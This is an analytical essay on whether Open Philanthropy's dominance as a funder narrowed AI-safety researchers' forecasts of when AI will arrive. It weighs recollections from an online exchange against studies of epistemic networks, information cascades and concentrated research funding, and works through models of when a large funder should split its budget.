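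The record partly contradicts Yudkowsky on the question of who held power. According to the Open Philanthropy essay *Three key issues I've changed my mind about*, the organisation gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers when it chose grants. Karnofsky, who was in charge of the AI programme, wrote in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, that he had little sympathy for anyone who thought the odds of an AI takeover were "under 10% or over 90%". He now says that this was roughly his view for most of the relevant period, which means he rejected the figure that Yudkowsky says controlled the programme.

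This evidence concerns how dangerous AI would be, and it is weaker on when AI would arrive. Nobody in the exchange named a senior grantmaker who, before ChatGPT, had a median timeline well under 30 years and used it to choose grants. The nearest example comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who recalls that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years around 2017, and that people connected to it generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

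Yudkowsky brought up the ship again in reply. He thought Open Philanthropy staff imagined that even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without them. He doubted this because, in his view, nothing broke the deadlock until ChatGPT, and from then on the influence of Open Philanthropy's opinions did net harm. Shlegeris asked whether this meant that his own evidence had no bearing on the claim Yudkowsky wanted people to contradict. The evidence did bear on the claim that long timelines controlled the grants. But the argument was now about publicity, and Shlegeris conceded that he wasn't contradicting Yudkowsky on that point. Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to encourage people to plan for AI arriving in less than 30 years, which is weaker than telling them to expect it.

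### What grantees took from the funder

Even if Open Philanthropy's money went to preparing for early AI, researchers might still have adopted its later forecast. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with Yudkowsky that a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk fairly summarised the organisation's views around 2020. But the researcher said Open Philanthropy's staff worked hard to stop grantees from copying those views. When the group asked someone there for their view on a question, the person refused to answer for fear that grantees would adjust their own views to match the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating and protested that the group was far too opinionated to do that.

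Yudkowsky remembers staff doing the opposite and telling MIRI which reports its applications would have to address. Both memories could be accurate, since they involve different staff, who may have had different policies. Withholding private opinions also accomplishes less when the organisation publishes reports of several hundred pages on the same questions. An applicant who couldn't get an answer from a programme officer could still look up Cotra's median forecast, even if the officer disagreed with it.

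The same researcher accepted that some communities had deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that they did so more because they thought its staff reasoned well than because it had money. The researcher compared this with deference to Yudkowsky himself, who has many followers but few grants to give, and thought that both groups underestimate how much they defer. If the guess is right, a funder with the same money but no respected thinkers would have influenced forecasts much less. That is a problem for premise 2 as a general claim about dominant funders, but less of a problem when the premise is applied to Open Philanthropy, which had both money and respected thinkers.

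Other people who were there disagree about how much influence Open Philanthropy had. One commenter in a separate discussion remembers the biological anchors report as very influential, and the organisation as politically controlling in ways that affected how freely people thought about AI. This commenter argued that a powerful body doesn't have to punish anyone over timelines specifically, because people will compliment a dictator's clothes without being asked. Another, describing 2022, saw no sign that Open Philanthropy controlled anyone's timelines. General pressure to conform is hard to rule out, but it is also hard to connect to a particular forecast, because someone trying to please a funder has to know which forecast it would prefer.

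Yudkowsky said that if officials tell applicants that AI is probably many years away and won't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case, the result "tends to be papers that make net negative contributions". When asked why an official's doubts should spoil a sincere researcher's work, he cited selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but had no estimate of how much each contributed.

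Those are premises 3 and 2, applied to the content of research. The idea could also undermine the defence that Shlegeris and Karnofsky offered. If a funder's doubts lower the quality of the work it pays for, backing early AI at a 10% credence isn't equivalent to backing it with conviction, and a budget split across forecasts might buy half-hearted work on every forecast except the one the funder favours. But Yudkowsky didn't name any such papers. Redwood's work on AI control is an awkward case for him, because Open Philanthropy supported Redwood and the work is about handling AI systems that may be actively hostile.

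The example he did give was of a funder hiring superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and being told that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it then did. Two replies to the post weakened this example. One commenter looked up the forecasting tournament that Yudkowsky seemed to mean and found that the superforecasters had given the event at least a 5% chance. Another pointed out that superforecasters had been much more sceptical of AI than Open Philanthropy was. The biological anchors report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost $300 million, much less than forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have guessed.

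Yudkowsky suggested that the forecasters had sensed a demand for a particular kind of disagreement. He said that Open Philanthropy's contest for critiques of its views on AI had given all its prize money to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, while its own staff later moved in the opposite direction. The commenter replied that an equally good story was that the funder wanted extreme forecasts from outsiders to make its own look moderate. The commenter also believed that Open Philanthropy had taken on the contest only because FTX started it and then collapsed, and that it hadn't been excited by the entries.

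The commenter's argument was stronger. If forecasters who agree with a funder are flattering it, and those who disagree are giving it the disagreement it secretly wants, no forecast could count as independent. Steinhardt added that Open Philanthropy had also paid for forecasts he commissioned from a different company, and those were too low as well. So were the forecasts of some strong forecasters specialising in AI, whom he had used as a check. Nearly everyone underestimated progress in those years, whoever was paying them. Yudkowsky conceded that he should move somewhat towards thinking that the superforecasters had been honest but wrong.

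### How widely forecasts varied

If the field had adopted a dominant funder's forecast, researchers' own forecasts should have clustered around it. The most precise evidence comes from Oxford, which Yudkowsky had included in his accusation. In 2017 Toby Ord asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each date. They didn't see one another's curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

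The group's middle forecast was 2034, which was 17 years away, far sooner than the 30 years Yudkowsky attributes to Oxford. The forecasts spanned 55 years, which shows that colleagues in one small institute could disagree widely. Ord's data is good evidence against that part of the charge, although eight people are a small sample and Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, was not among them. The data is much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy's influence, because the exercise came three years before the biological anchors report. Repeating the exercise in 2021 with the same people would have shown whether they moved towards 2050.

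Shorter timelines were also circulating elsewhere. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* describes a personal shift between 2016 and 2018, from expecting AGI in 25 to 100 years to thinking ten years plausible and thirty quite likely. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a confidential 2018 talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, fearing that outsiders would conclude that AI was worth building but not that it was dangerous. If that is accurate, anyone who deferred to the published forecast was relying on a longer timeline than some insiders believed.

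An EA Forum user, writing once Davidson's model was available, complained about Open Philanthropy's timelines in the years after the report. The user had the impression that Open Philanthropy, like the average funder, had timelines two to three times as long as the median safety researcher's. According to the user, most safety researchers thought AGI would need between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, which is mostly below Cotra's middle guesses. The user suspected that funders noticed the gap and dismissed it because they thought people who go into AI safety are unusually excited about AI. Karnofsky had raised that concern about expert surveys in 2016.

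This is one person's impression, with no survey behind it. But if it is even roughly right, it is evidence against premise 2, because researchers who depended on Open Philanthropy's money kept expecting AI much sooner than Open Philanthropy did, although many people in the wider community said they deferred to Cotra on timelines. It is also evidence against the simplest form of premise 3, because a funder that selected for its own forecast wouldn't have ended up funding a field that disagreed with it.

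### If the long forecast had been right

Events since 2020 have favoured the shorter forecasts, enough that Karnofsky changed his own mind. But the contest between Cotra and Yudkowsky is closer than it may appear. Yudkowsky avoided giving dates, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. A commenter acknowledged that the bet and the remark were both partly jokes, but read them as implying a median of about 2028 to 2030. The commenter calculated that this forecast would beat Cotra's only if AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before 2037. Yudkowsky replied that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, but that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were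 too long.

Even if Cotra's median had been exactly right, people who adopted it without checking would have deferred just as much, and the funder would have had the same power over them. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt remembered the reports as earnest attempts by Open Philanthropy's staff to work things out in public, and thought it only a minor problem that they worked for a big funder. Yudkowsky agreed that the attempts were earnest, but objected that it is very hard to form beliefs that aren't coloured by what one's funders and friends will like, and that Open Philanthropy didn't know this was hard. On his account, the funder was itself deferring to the people around it, so a monoculture could begin without any funder imposing one.

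Kokotajlo rejected Cotra's forecast, yet he is the clearest case of its influence. He replaced the numbers in her spreadsheet with his own and got a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions, and he once argued that everyone's timelines should be variations on it. Yudkowsky doubted that a method that could give either 2030 or 2050 added anything, and suspected that the intuition came first. Either way, Open Philanthropy's research had given its critics a common way of thinking about the question as well as a date to dispute. Forecasters can have very different medians and still share a mistake, as they would have if they had all changed Cotra's guesses about brains but kept her figure for algorithms.

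Grants had little to do with that kind of influence. Splitting the grant budget between early and late AI would not have changed the spreadsheet, but paying a rival team to build a different model might have exposed the error sooner. Outside criticism was free, but it didn't necessarily have any effect. Yudkowsky had already written a long critique of the report, but he says the critique made roughly no difference to Open Philanthropy, even though the team had said it hoped readers would explain where it had gone wrong.

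The EA Forum user who complained about the gap in timelines asked Open Philanthropy to spend at least some of its budget on the assumption that safety researchers were right. If Shlegeris is correct, Open Philanthropy was already doing so in technical research. A laboratory study of how to control AI may be much the same whether AI is expected in 10 years or 30, but a campaign to warn the public that AI is coming soon makes sense mainly to someone who believes it. Shlegeris, a former grantee, did not know how Open Philanthropy treated such campaigns and recalled few in 2020 that were ready for funding. Perhaps nobody wanted to run one, or people who did had read the biological anchors report and decided not to apply.

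## What a shared forecast costs a field

According to premise 4, the uniformity that a dominant funder creates does harm beyond the ordinary risk of having the date wrong. Whether that is true depends on how people came to agree and on what they agree about. Astronomers agree on the date of the next solar eclipse, and funding some of them to assume a different date would waste money. If researchers had equally good grounds for expecting transformative AI in 2030, a funder would also waste money by supporting people who planned for 2045.

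### Consensus, monoculture and shared plans

A consensus is justified when people reach the same conclusion from separate evidence or by separate methods. If one of them has made a mistake, the others' reasons still stand. In an epistemic monoculture, people reach the same conclusion from the same few sources, so one bad number can mislead all of them. Someone who surveys only people's conclusions can't distinguish a justified consensus from a monoculture.

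In biomedical research, how often a claim holds up depends partly on how independent its supporting papers are. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes against bulk experiments run by robots. The best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, held up 45.5% more often than chance would predict, compared with 19% for claims from a single paper. But papers with an author in common agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Claims were also less likely to hold up when a few authors had written many of the supporting papers and the teams had used similar methods.

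The study is observational, and small circles of authors may have chosen questions that were harder to settle. It also measures concentration among authors, not funders. Still, it is useful evidence for premise 4 because the robots' results provide a way to check the authors' findings, which AI forecasters won't have for their forecasts until AI arrives.

Researchers with early and late forecasts for AI can also choose the same plan, such as working on AI control. If progress stalled, those who had expected AI to arrive later could change direction quickly, but nobody in the field would have started the slow work yet.

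People can also share a forecast without sharing a plan. Ord argues that because well-informed experts disagree so much, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. If the whole field took his advice, its members would have much the same forecast, but the breadth of that forecast would give them reason to prepare for several dates, so a shared forecast does most harm when it is narrow.

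### How much forecasts vary in 2026

Published forecasts still differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050.

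| Forecaster | Event | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80%: 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Not given |
| Superforecasters on the panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given |
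| Experts on the panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 50%: 2039 to 2065 |

The last two rows leave out the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen this century. Including it lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2039 to roughly 20% (80% × 25%), while Ord gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038. Part of that gap comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

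The panel is not a sample of AI safety researchers, so it can't show whether the safety field itself has a monoculture. But Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, has supported organisations that publish very different dates. It funded Epoch AI, whose co-founder gives 2045, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the experts' date of 2050. It also funded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours published an illustrative forecast that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said was close to his own, and Patel's median for AI that learns on the job like a person is 2032. Open Philanthropy's funding evidently didn't make these groups agree. But forecasting is a large part of their work, and grantees who work on something else may have less reason to form an independent view.

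Forecasts vary less in the direction they move. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known people and forecasting communities that have published at least two dates. During 2025, most of those who changed their forecasts moved them later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Some of the chart's ranges are guesses, and it combines several definitions of AGI. The pattern also doesn't prove that forecasters were copying one another, since they would move together if they were all responding sensibly to the same news.

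Several apparently separate AI forecasts rely on some of the same data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long each would take a human expert. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, used these measurements to build its original forecasting model, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to predict METR's results. If success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to success in ordinary jobs, these forecasts could be wrong for the same reason.

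The field's work may be more uniform than its forecasts. Ord suspects that people in AI safety are betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because the whole portfolio is hard to see. Someone who replied to his essay disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. Both are impressions, and settling the question would require a count of projects by the date each assumes for AI's arrival. AI safety currently has a variety of forecast dates, but it may have little variety in its sources, and possibly in its plans.

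### Why fifty forecasters may count as three

A funder that consults 50 forecasters may get much less information than the number suggests. Suppose their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

where n is the number of forecasters. Adding more of them shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The effective number of independent forecasts is the number of unrelated forecasters whose average would be equally accurate:

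n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Forecasters | Effective number at ρ = 0.05 | Effective number at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 3.3 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 50 forecasters to 500 adds almost nothing. Ten people from a different tradition would help far more. If their errors were equally correlated with one another but uncorrelated with those of the original 50, they would add the equivalent of 2.7 independent forecasts, for a total of 5.9. To reach that total, the funder would have to weight each group by its effective number. If it weighted all 60 people equally, the total would be only 4.4.

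Nobody can calculate ρ for AI timelines yet, because forecast errors can't be measured until the event has happened. The spread of published dates doesn't show it, because a shared mistake could make every forecast ten years later than it would otherwise have been, and the dates could still be decades apart.

Very different people can make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel and members of the public how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, by METR's measure. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. All three groups had probably guessed too low, since more than seven months of the year remained.

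A funder who wants independent forecasts has to pay for different evidence and methods. Funding one group to prepare for 2030 and another to prepare for 2045 won't produce independent forecasts if both take theirs from the same model.

### How a funder can mistake its influence for evidence

A dominant funder has particular trouble judging whether a field's agreement is independent, because the funder may have caused it. Suppose the funder's median forecast is 2032 and its grantees, left to themselves, would say 2040. The funder publishes its date, and the grantees move halfway towards it, to 2036. The funder then surveys them, mistakes 2036 for their independent opinion and moves halfway as well, to 2034. After two more rounds, both forecasts are in the second half of 2034, less than two months apart.

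Nobody has learned anything about AI in the meantime. If the two sides had told each other their original forecasts once and given them equal weight, they would have settled on 2036. Instead, the funder's original forecast has ended up with twice the weight of the grantees'. The effect on confidence may be worse, because an eight-year disagreement has disappeared and the funder could easily take this as a sign that the field has examined its forecast and found it sound.

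A funder's selection of grantees can produce the same illusion even if no grantee defers. Suppose 100 people apply for grants, and half of them expect AI to arrive early. The funder supports 40 of those and 10 of the others. When it surveys its grantees, 80% expect AI to arrive early, although only 50% of the applicants did.

Economists study a related effect called an information cascade. Zollman (2025) explains it with a bag of marbles in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. People take turns drawing three marbles in private, then announce whether they think the bag holds more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has heard three people say "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which already cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the second announcement adds a little more evidence for red. The fourth person therefore says "red" too,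 as does everyone afterwards who reasons in the same way. A long run of agreement may therefore rest on only one or two draws.

Everyone in this example reasons well, so a field could fall into a cascade even if nobody is vain or afraid of losing grants. In laboratory versions, groups waste much of their combined information. Some participants ignore the announcements and go by their own marbles, which helps the people behind them. But participants also give too much weight to announcements made late in a cascade. Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, describe the general danger that evidence gets inflated as it passes from person to person, when people report others' beliefs along with what they have seen themselves.

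Forecasters sometimes openly update on one another's forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes that everyone had been moving their dates earlier and treats this as a reason to move again. That is reasonable if the other forecasters had evidence the author lacked. But if they were also updating on one another, the same evidence gets counted several times.

There are easy ways to weaken the loop that don't require a funder to change any grants. A funder can collect other people's forecasts before it publishes its own, and can include people it doesn't pay. Another person who replied to Ord's essay usually states probabilities close to what they believed before deferring to anyone, to avoid deference cascades.

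### How a well-connected field can settle too early

Research on stomach ulcers is a good example of a field dropping the right idea too soon. In the early twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer looked at biopsies from over 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial explanation for over two decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium is the main cause.

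Palmer appears to have made an honest mistake, and his colleagues had good reason to believe such a large study. But they erred as a group, because so many stopped looking at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of this problem.

1. A small group of researchers chooses between two methods. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 50.1%, but the researchers don't know this.
2. Each researcher starts with a random opinion of both methods.
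3. In every round, each researcher tries whichever method they currently think is better 1,000 times.
4. They see their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and update their opinions by Bayes's rule.
5. After 10,000 rounds, the simulation checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

Groups did best when the researchers formed a ring and each saw the results of only two neighbours. They did worse when one researcher at the centre was connected to everybody, and worst when everyone saw everyone's results. In a fully connected group, an unlucky run of results with the better method reaches everyone at once. They all switch to the other method, so nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. In a ring, some researchers don't see the unlucky results in time and keep using the better method.

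Stubborn researchers can protect a good idea in the same way. But when Zollman made them both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree within the 10,000 rounds. Diversity helped only if it lasted long enough for a fair test of both methods and then gave way to agreement.

The model only partly fits AI timelines, and it gives more support to varied projects than to varied forecasts. Its researchers learn about a method only by using it, whereas evidence about when AI will arrive keeps coming whatever safety researchers work on, because companies release new AI systems and anyone can see how good they are. A field that has settled on 2030 will find out it was wrong if AI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, so it can't get stuck on a mistaken date the way ulcer researchers got stuck on the acid theory. But nobody will learn whether teaching high-school students about AI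 safety produces good researchers unless somebody tries it.

### How narrow the result is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with other success rates and group sizes. With six researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and had effectively disappeared at 53%. The advantage also shrank as the groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group settled on the better method 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. The fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977.

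A ring network that takes about a hundred times as long to reach the right answer, and reaches it only slightly more often, would be a poor choice for a field that may have only a few years. Its advantage in accuracy is largest where researchers are few, data is scarce and the options are nearly equal. AI safety may meet the first two conditions, but nobody can check the third in advance, because the difference between the options is what researchers are trying to discover. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor advice in general.

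They don't reject diversity itself. Temporary disagreement helped across the different models, although it mattered less when the problem was easy. They also list larger groups, more data and researchers who deliberately test the option they think is worse as better ways to improve a field's results than cutting communication. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* distinguishes between widening the range of solutions a group explores and slowing the spread of information. A funder can widen the range by paying somebody to pursue an unfashionable approach, without limiting communication.

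Zollman largely agrees in his later review of the field. He writes that variety is valuable for hard problems but of little use for easy ones, and warns that some ways of preserving it slow down learning or split a community into hostile camps. He also explains that researchers left to themselves may explore too little, because each bears the burden of trying an option that looks inferior while everyone benefits from the result. A dominant funder is in a good position to fund such attempts, because it cares about the whole field's results.

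### Experiments on crowds

Zollman and his critics model researchers who gather new evidence. Psychologists have tested what happens when people only hear one another's estimates, with conflicting results.

*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) recounts an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which communication made a crowd less wise by reducing its members' independence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains how this can happen. People who learn what others have guessed tend to move towards the most common answers, so the estimates bunch together. If the crowd was biased to begin with, its members then agree more closely on a number that may be far from the truth.

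Becker and colleagues (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to Danchev and colleagues, Becker's experiment suggested that groups may do best in decentralised networks, even better than when everyone works alone. Groups became less accurate when a few central people dominated, because the group's estimate moved towards those people's first guesses.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to try to reconcile the findings. It found that network shape alone couldn't explain the results, because the effect of centralisation depended on how people's estimates were distributed before they heard from anyone else.

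A dominant funder that publishes forecasts is central in Becker's sense. His result suggests that researchers can safely compare forecasts, but a single prominent forecast may pull them all in one direction. Whether this makes them less accurate depends partly on how good that forecast is. These experiments used questions with known answers and participants who had little at stake, so they can't show how strongly researchers respond to a funder they rely on for their salaries.

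### Simulations of a single funder

The most relevant model for a grantmaker is Avin's in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, which studies a field with one central funder. The model represents possible research projects as squares on a grid, with similar projects close together. Each square's height represents the importance of what the project would discover. The important projects form hills, and nobody knows at the start where they are.

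Scientists receive grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist's discovery adds to the field's total, and the scientist applies for a new grant to work on the most promising neighbouring square. New applicants appear at random places on the grid. Every year for 50 years, the funder picks from both groups and funds about one application in five. Avin compared several ways of choosing which applications to fund.

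| Rule | How the funder chooses |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The most important projects, wherever they are |
| Peer review | The most important projects among those close to earlier work |
| Lottery | Applicants at random |
| No newcomers | The original scientists only |
| Triage | Half by peer review, half at random among projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge |

No real funder can match the benchmark of perfect knowledge. Under peer review, the funder can judge a project only if it lies within two squares of something scientists have already tried. Avin based that limit on a study in which reviewers marked proposals down sharply once more than 70% of their key terms were new.

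The importance of projects also changes over time. A completed project has no value for the next person who attempts it. A major discovery makes similar projects less novel and opens up a new hill elsewhere on the grid. With all three effects included, the lottery and triage produced much more than peer review on grids of 100 by 100 squares or larger. On large grids they did about as well as perfect knowledge. Under peer review, scientists kept returning to areas where they had already made the main discoveries, while random choice sent some of them to places nobody had explored.

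Triage is the rule most like a split budget, and it did better than peer review even when reviewers could judge projects four or five squares away. This gives a funder that doubts its own judgement a good reason to set aside part of its budget for work it can't assess.

Avin's model is a weaker argument for splitting a budget between timelines. The benefit appeared only on large grids, with 10,000 or more possible projects, whereas a choice between early and late AI has two or three options. The simulations also ran for 50 years, or about ten successive grants. If AI arrives in five years, exploration has only one round of grants to produce results. In the model, all scientists are equally skilled and can't share findings while they work. Avin acknowledges that the model implicitly favours variety by placing new opportunities far from old ones, and warns against basing policy directly on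 a single idealised model.

### Studies of concentrated research funding

Real grants provide some evidence on whether concentrating money is wasteful. *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give large sums to a few scientists or smaller sums to many. Most of the arguments in those papers favoured spreading the money more widely. In many of the empirical studies, returns stayed flat or diminished as grants grew, so doubling a grant less than doubled the published output.

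Researchers have also proposed going further than a wider spread of grants, with "baseline funding" that gives every scientist a small, steady sum. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding?*, extended Avin's model to compare this with a lottery, noting that steady money is supposed to encourage long-term research. A funder with short timelines would be inclined to cut such research.

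These studies support premise 4 only indirectly, because they concern how many people get money, not how many different forecasts those people hold. A funder could give 500 small grants to researchers who all expect AI in 2030, or three large ones to groups with very different views. Papers and citations are also poor measures of success in AI safety, where one useful result in time could matter more than a hundred published afterwards. The studies do provide some evidence for diminishing returns, which gives a large funder a reason to spread its money whether or not uniform beliefs do any harm.

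### The price of variety

Money spent on preparing for the wrong date does less good than it could have done elsewhere. In the invented example from the start of the argument, a funder with a 70% credence in early AI loses 33 units of good on average by moving $10 million of its $100 million to long-timeline work. Suppose that it spends this much every year and that AI does come late. If the long-timeline groups persuade it to change course a year sooner than it otherwise would have, the other $90 million does 12 units of good per million that year instead of 2, a gain of 900. The groups would then justify their extra cost if, in the case where AI comes late, they had about a 12% chance of succeeding:

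33 / (0.30 × 900) ≈ 0.12

That seems achievable if the funder listens, though Yudkowsky says his critique of the biological anchors report had almost no effect. In this calculation, funding dissent is worthwhile only if the dissent affects later grants, or if the groups would be useful in some other way when the forecast failed.

The result is also very sensitive to the funder's confidence. At a 90% credence in early AI, moving the same $10 million loses 71 units, and the groups would need a 79% chance of bringing the change forward by a year. If a funder mistook its own influence for independent confirmation and so went from 70% to 90%, it would conclude that variety was no longer worth funding at the time when it most needed people who disagreed with it.

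Time and talent are harder to replace than money. A capable researcher who spends three years on a project that can't pay off before 2035 will have contributed little if AI arrives in 2029, and no later grant can restore those years. The person who tries to avoid deference cascades sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines. If work has to be finished before full automation to be useful, a five-year project has a 50% chance of coming too late under that forecast, compared with 20% under Ord's.

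## When a large share justifies splitting the budget

Premise 5 works as a claim about large funders only if their influence on the field is worth more per dollar than a small donor's. A dominant funder could change what researchers believe, decide which groups survive and do real harm by making them all alike, and still have no more reason than anyone else to split its budget. A $10,000 donor also has a tiny influence on the field, and gives up only a tiny amount of good by moving the money to a rival forecast.

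### Why size cancels out

Let a funder have a budget of b in a field that spends T altogether. Count the good done by a dollar on the funder's favourite forecast as 1, and the good done by a dollar on a rival forecast as r, which is less than 1. In the invented example with a 70% credence in early AI, r is 4.3/7.6, or about 0.57. If the funder moves a fraction d of its budget to the rival, it gives up

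d·b·(1 − r)

Now suppose that influence is proportional to money. The move shifts a share d·b/T of the field's spending, and brings a benefit of

k·d·b/T

where k stands for how much the field gains from variety. The benefit exceeds the cost when k/T > 1 − r. The budget has dropped out, so a $10,000 donor and a $1 billion funder should make the same choice. The fraction d has dropped out as well. If moving the first dollar is worthwhile, so is moving the last, and neither of them should split anything. The earlier claim that a small donor should ignore field influence relied on a different assumption, that $10,000 is too little to have any effect at all.

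Some rules for dividing money also ignore the size of the budget. In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit propose that the effective altruism community should spread its resources by one such rule, "softmax". It gives each option a weight of e^(v/t), where v is the option's estimated value and t is a "temperature" that is high when people know little. For two options with values of 7.6 and 4.3, a temperature of 1.5 gives a 90:10 split and a temperature of 4 gives roughly 70:30.

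Leech and Kulveit do think a funder's size matters, but because of diminishing returns. Someone adding a little money to a field needs to know only what the next dollar will do, while someone who sets the field's total has to consider how returns change as the total grows. This argument would hold even if no researcher ever copied a funder. They also make one point that bears on influence, which is that people who work on something other than the community's top priority feel they have to justify it, and sometimes bend their beliefs to do so, for instance by lengthening their AI timelines. A funder that openly paid for second-ranked work would give people less reason to bend their beliefs.

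### Influence that grows faster than money

A funder's size matters again if its influence grows faster than its share of the money. This could happen because grantees have no other funder to turn to. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and only one buyer. Sellers can ignore the tastes of a buyer who takes 5% of their goods, but they have to cater to a buyer who takes nearly all of them.

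As a funder's share of the field's money rises, the number of organisations that it alone supports can rise much faster. Suppose that every organisation has two grants of equal size, and that each grant independently comes from a given funder with a probability equal to that funder's share of the money. A funder with 5% of the money supplies both grants to 0.25% of organisations. A funder with 54%, Coefficient Giving's estimated share for 2026, supplies both to 29%. The larger funder has about 11 times as much money as the smaller one but is the sole backer of about 117 times as many organisations.

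Suppose the harm from uniformity rises with the square of the share of the field's money that one funder puts on one forecast. Cutting that share from 80% to 79% lowers the square by 80² − 79² = 159, while cutting it from 5% to 4% lowers the square by 9. Moving one percentage point of the field's money to other forecasts therefore reduces the harm about 18 times as much when the share is 80% as when it is 5%, though it costs the same.

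This assumption also allows a rough test of whether to move any money. Let h be the fraction of the field's good that would be lost if one funder's forecast governed every grant, and let s be the funder's share. The harm is h·T·s², and the first dollar moved reduces it by 2hs. Moving that dollar is worthwhile if h is greater than (1 − r)/(2s). The last column of the table gives this threshold for h when r = 0.57.

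| Share on one forecast | Benefit of moving one point, compared with 5% | Loss from complete uniformity needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Over 100% |
| 11% (Longview, 2026) | 2.3 | Over 100% |
| 54% (Coefficient Giving, 2026) | 11.9 | 40% |
| 72% (Coefficient Giving, 2025) | 15.9 | 30% |
| 80% | 17.7 | 27% |

On these assumptions, a funder with less than about 22% of the money never has a reason to split its budget if the harm from uniformity can't exceed all the good the field does. Coefficient Giving might have a reason, but 40% is a high bar, because the funder's credence already allows for the ordinary chance of being wrong. Splitting is easiest to justify when the funder considers the options nearly equal. If a dollar on the rival forecast does 90% as much good as a dollar on the favourite, the bar drops to 9%.

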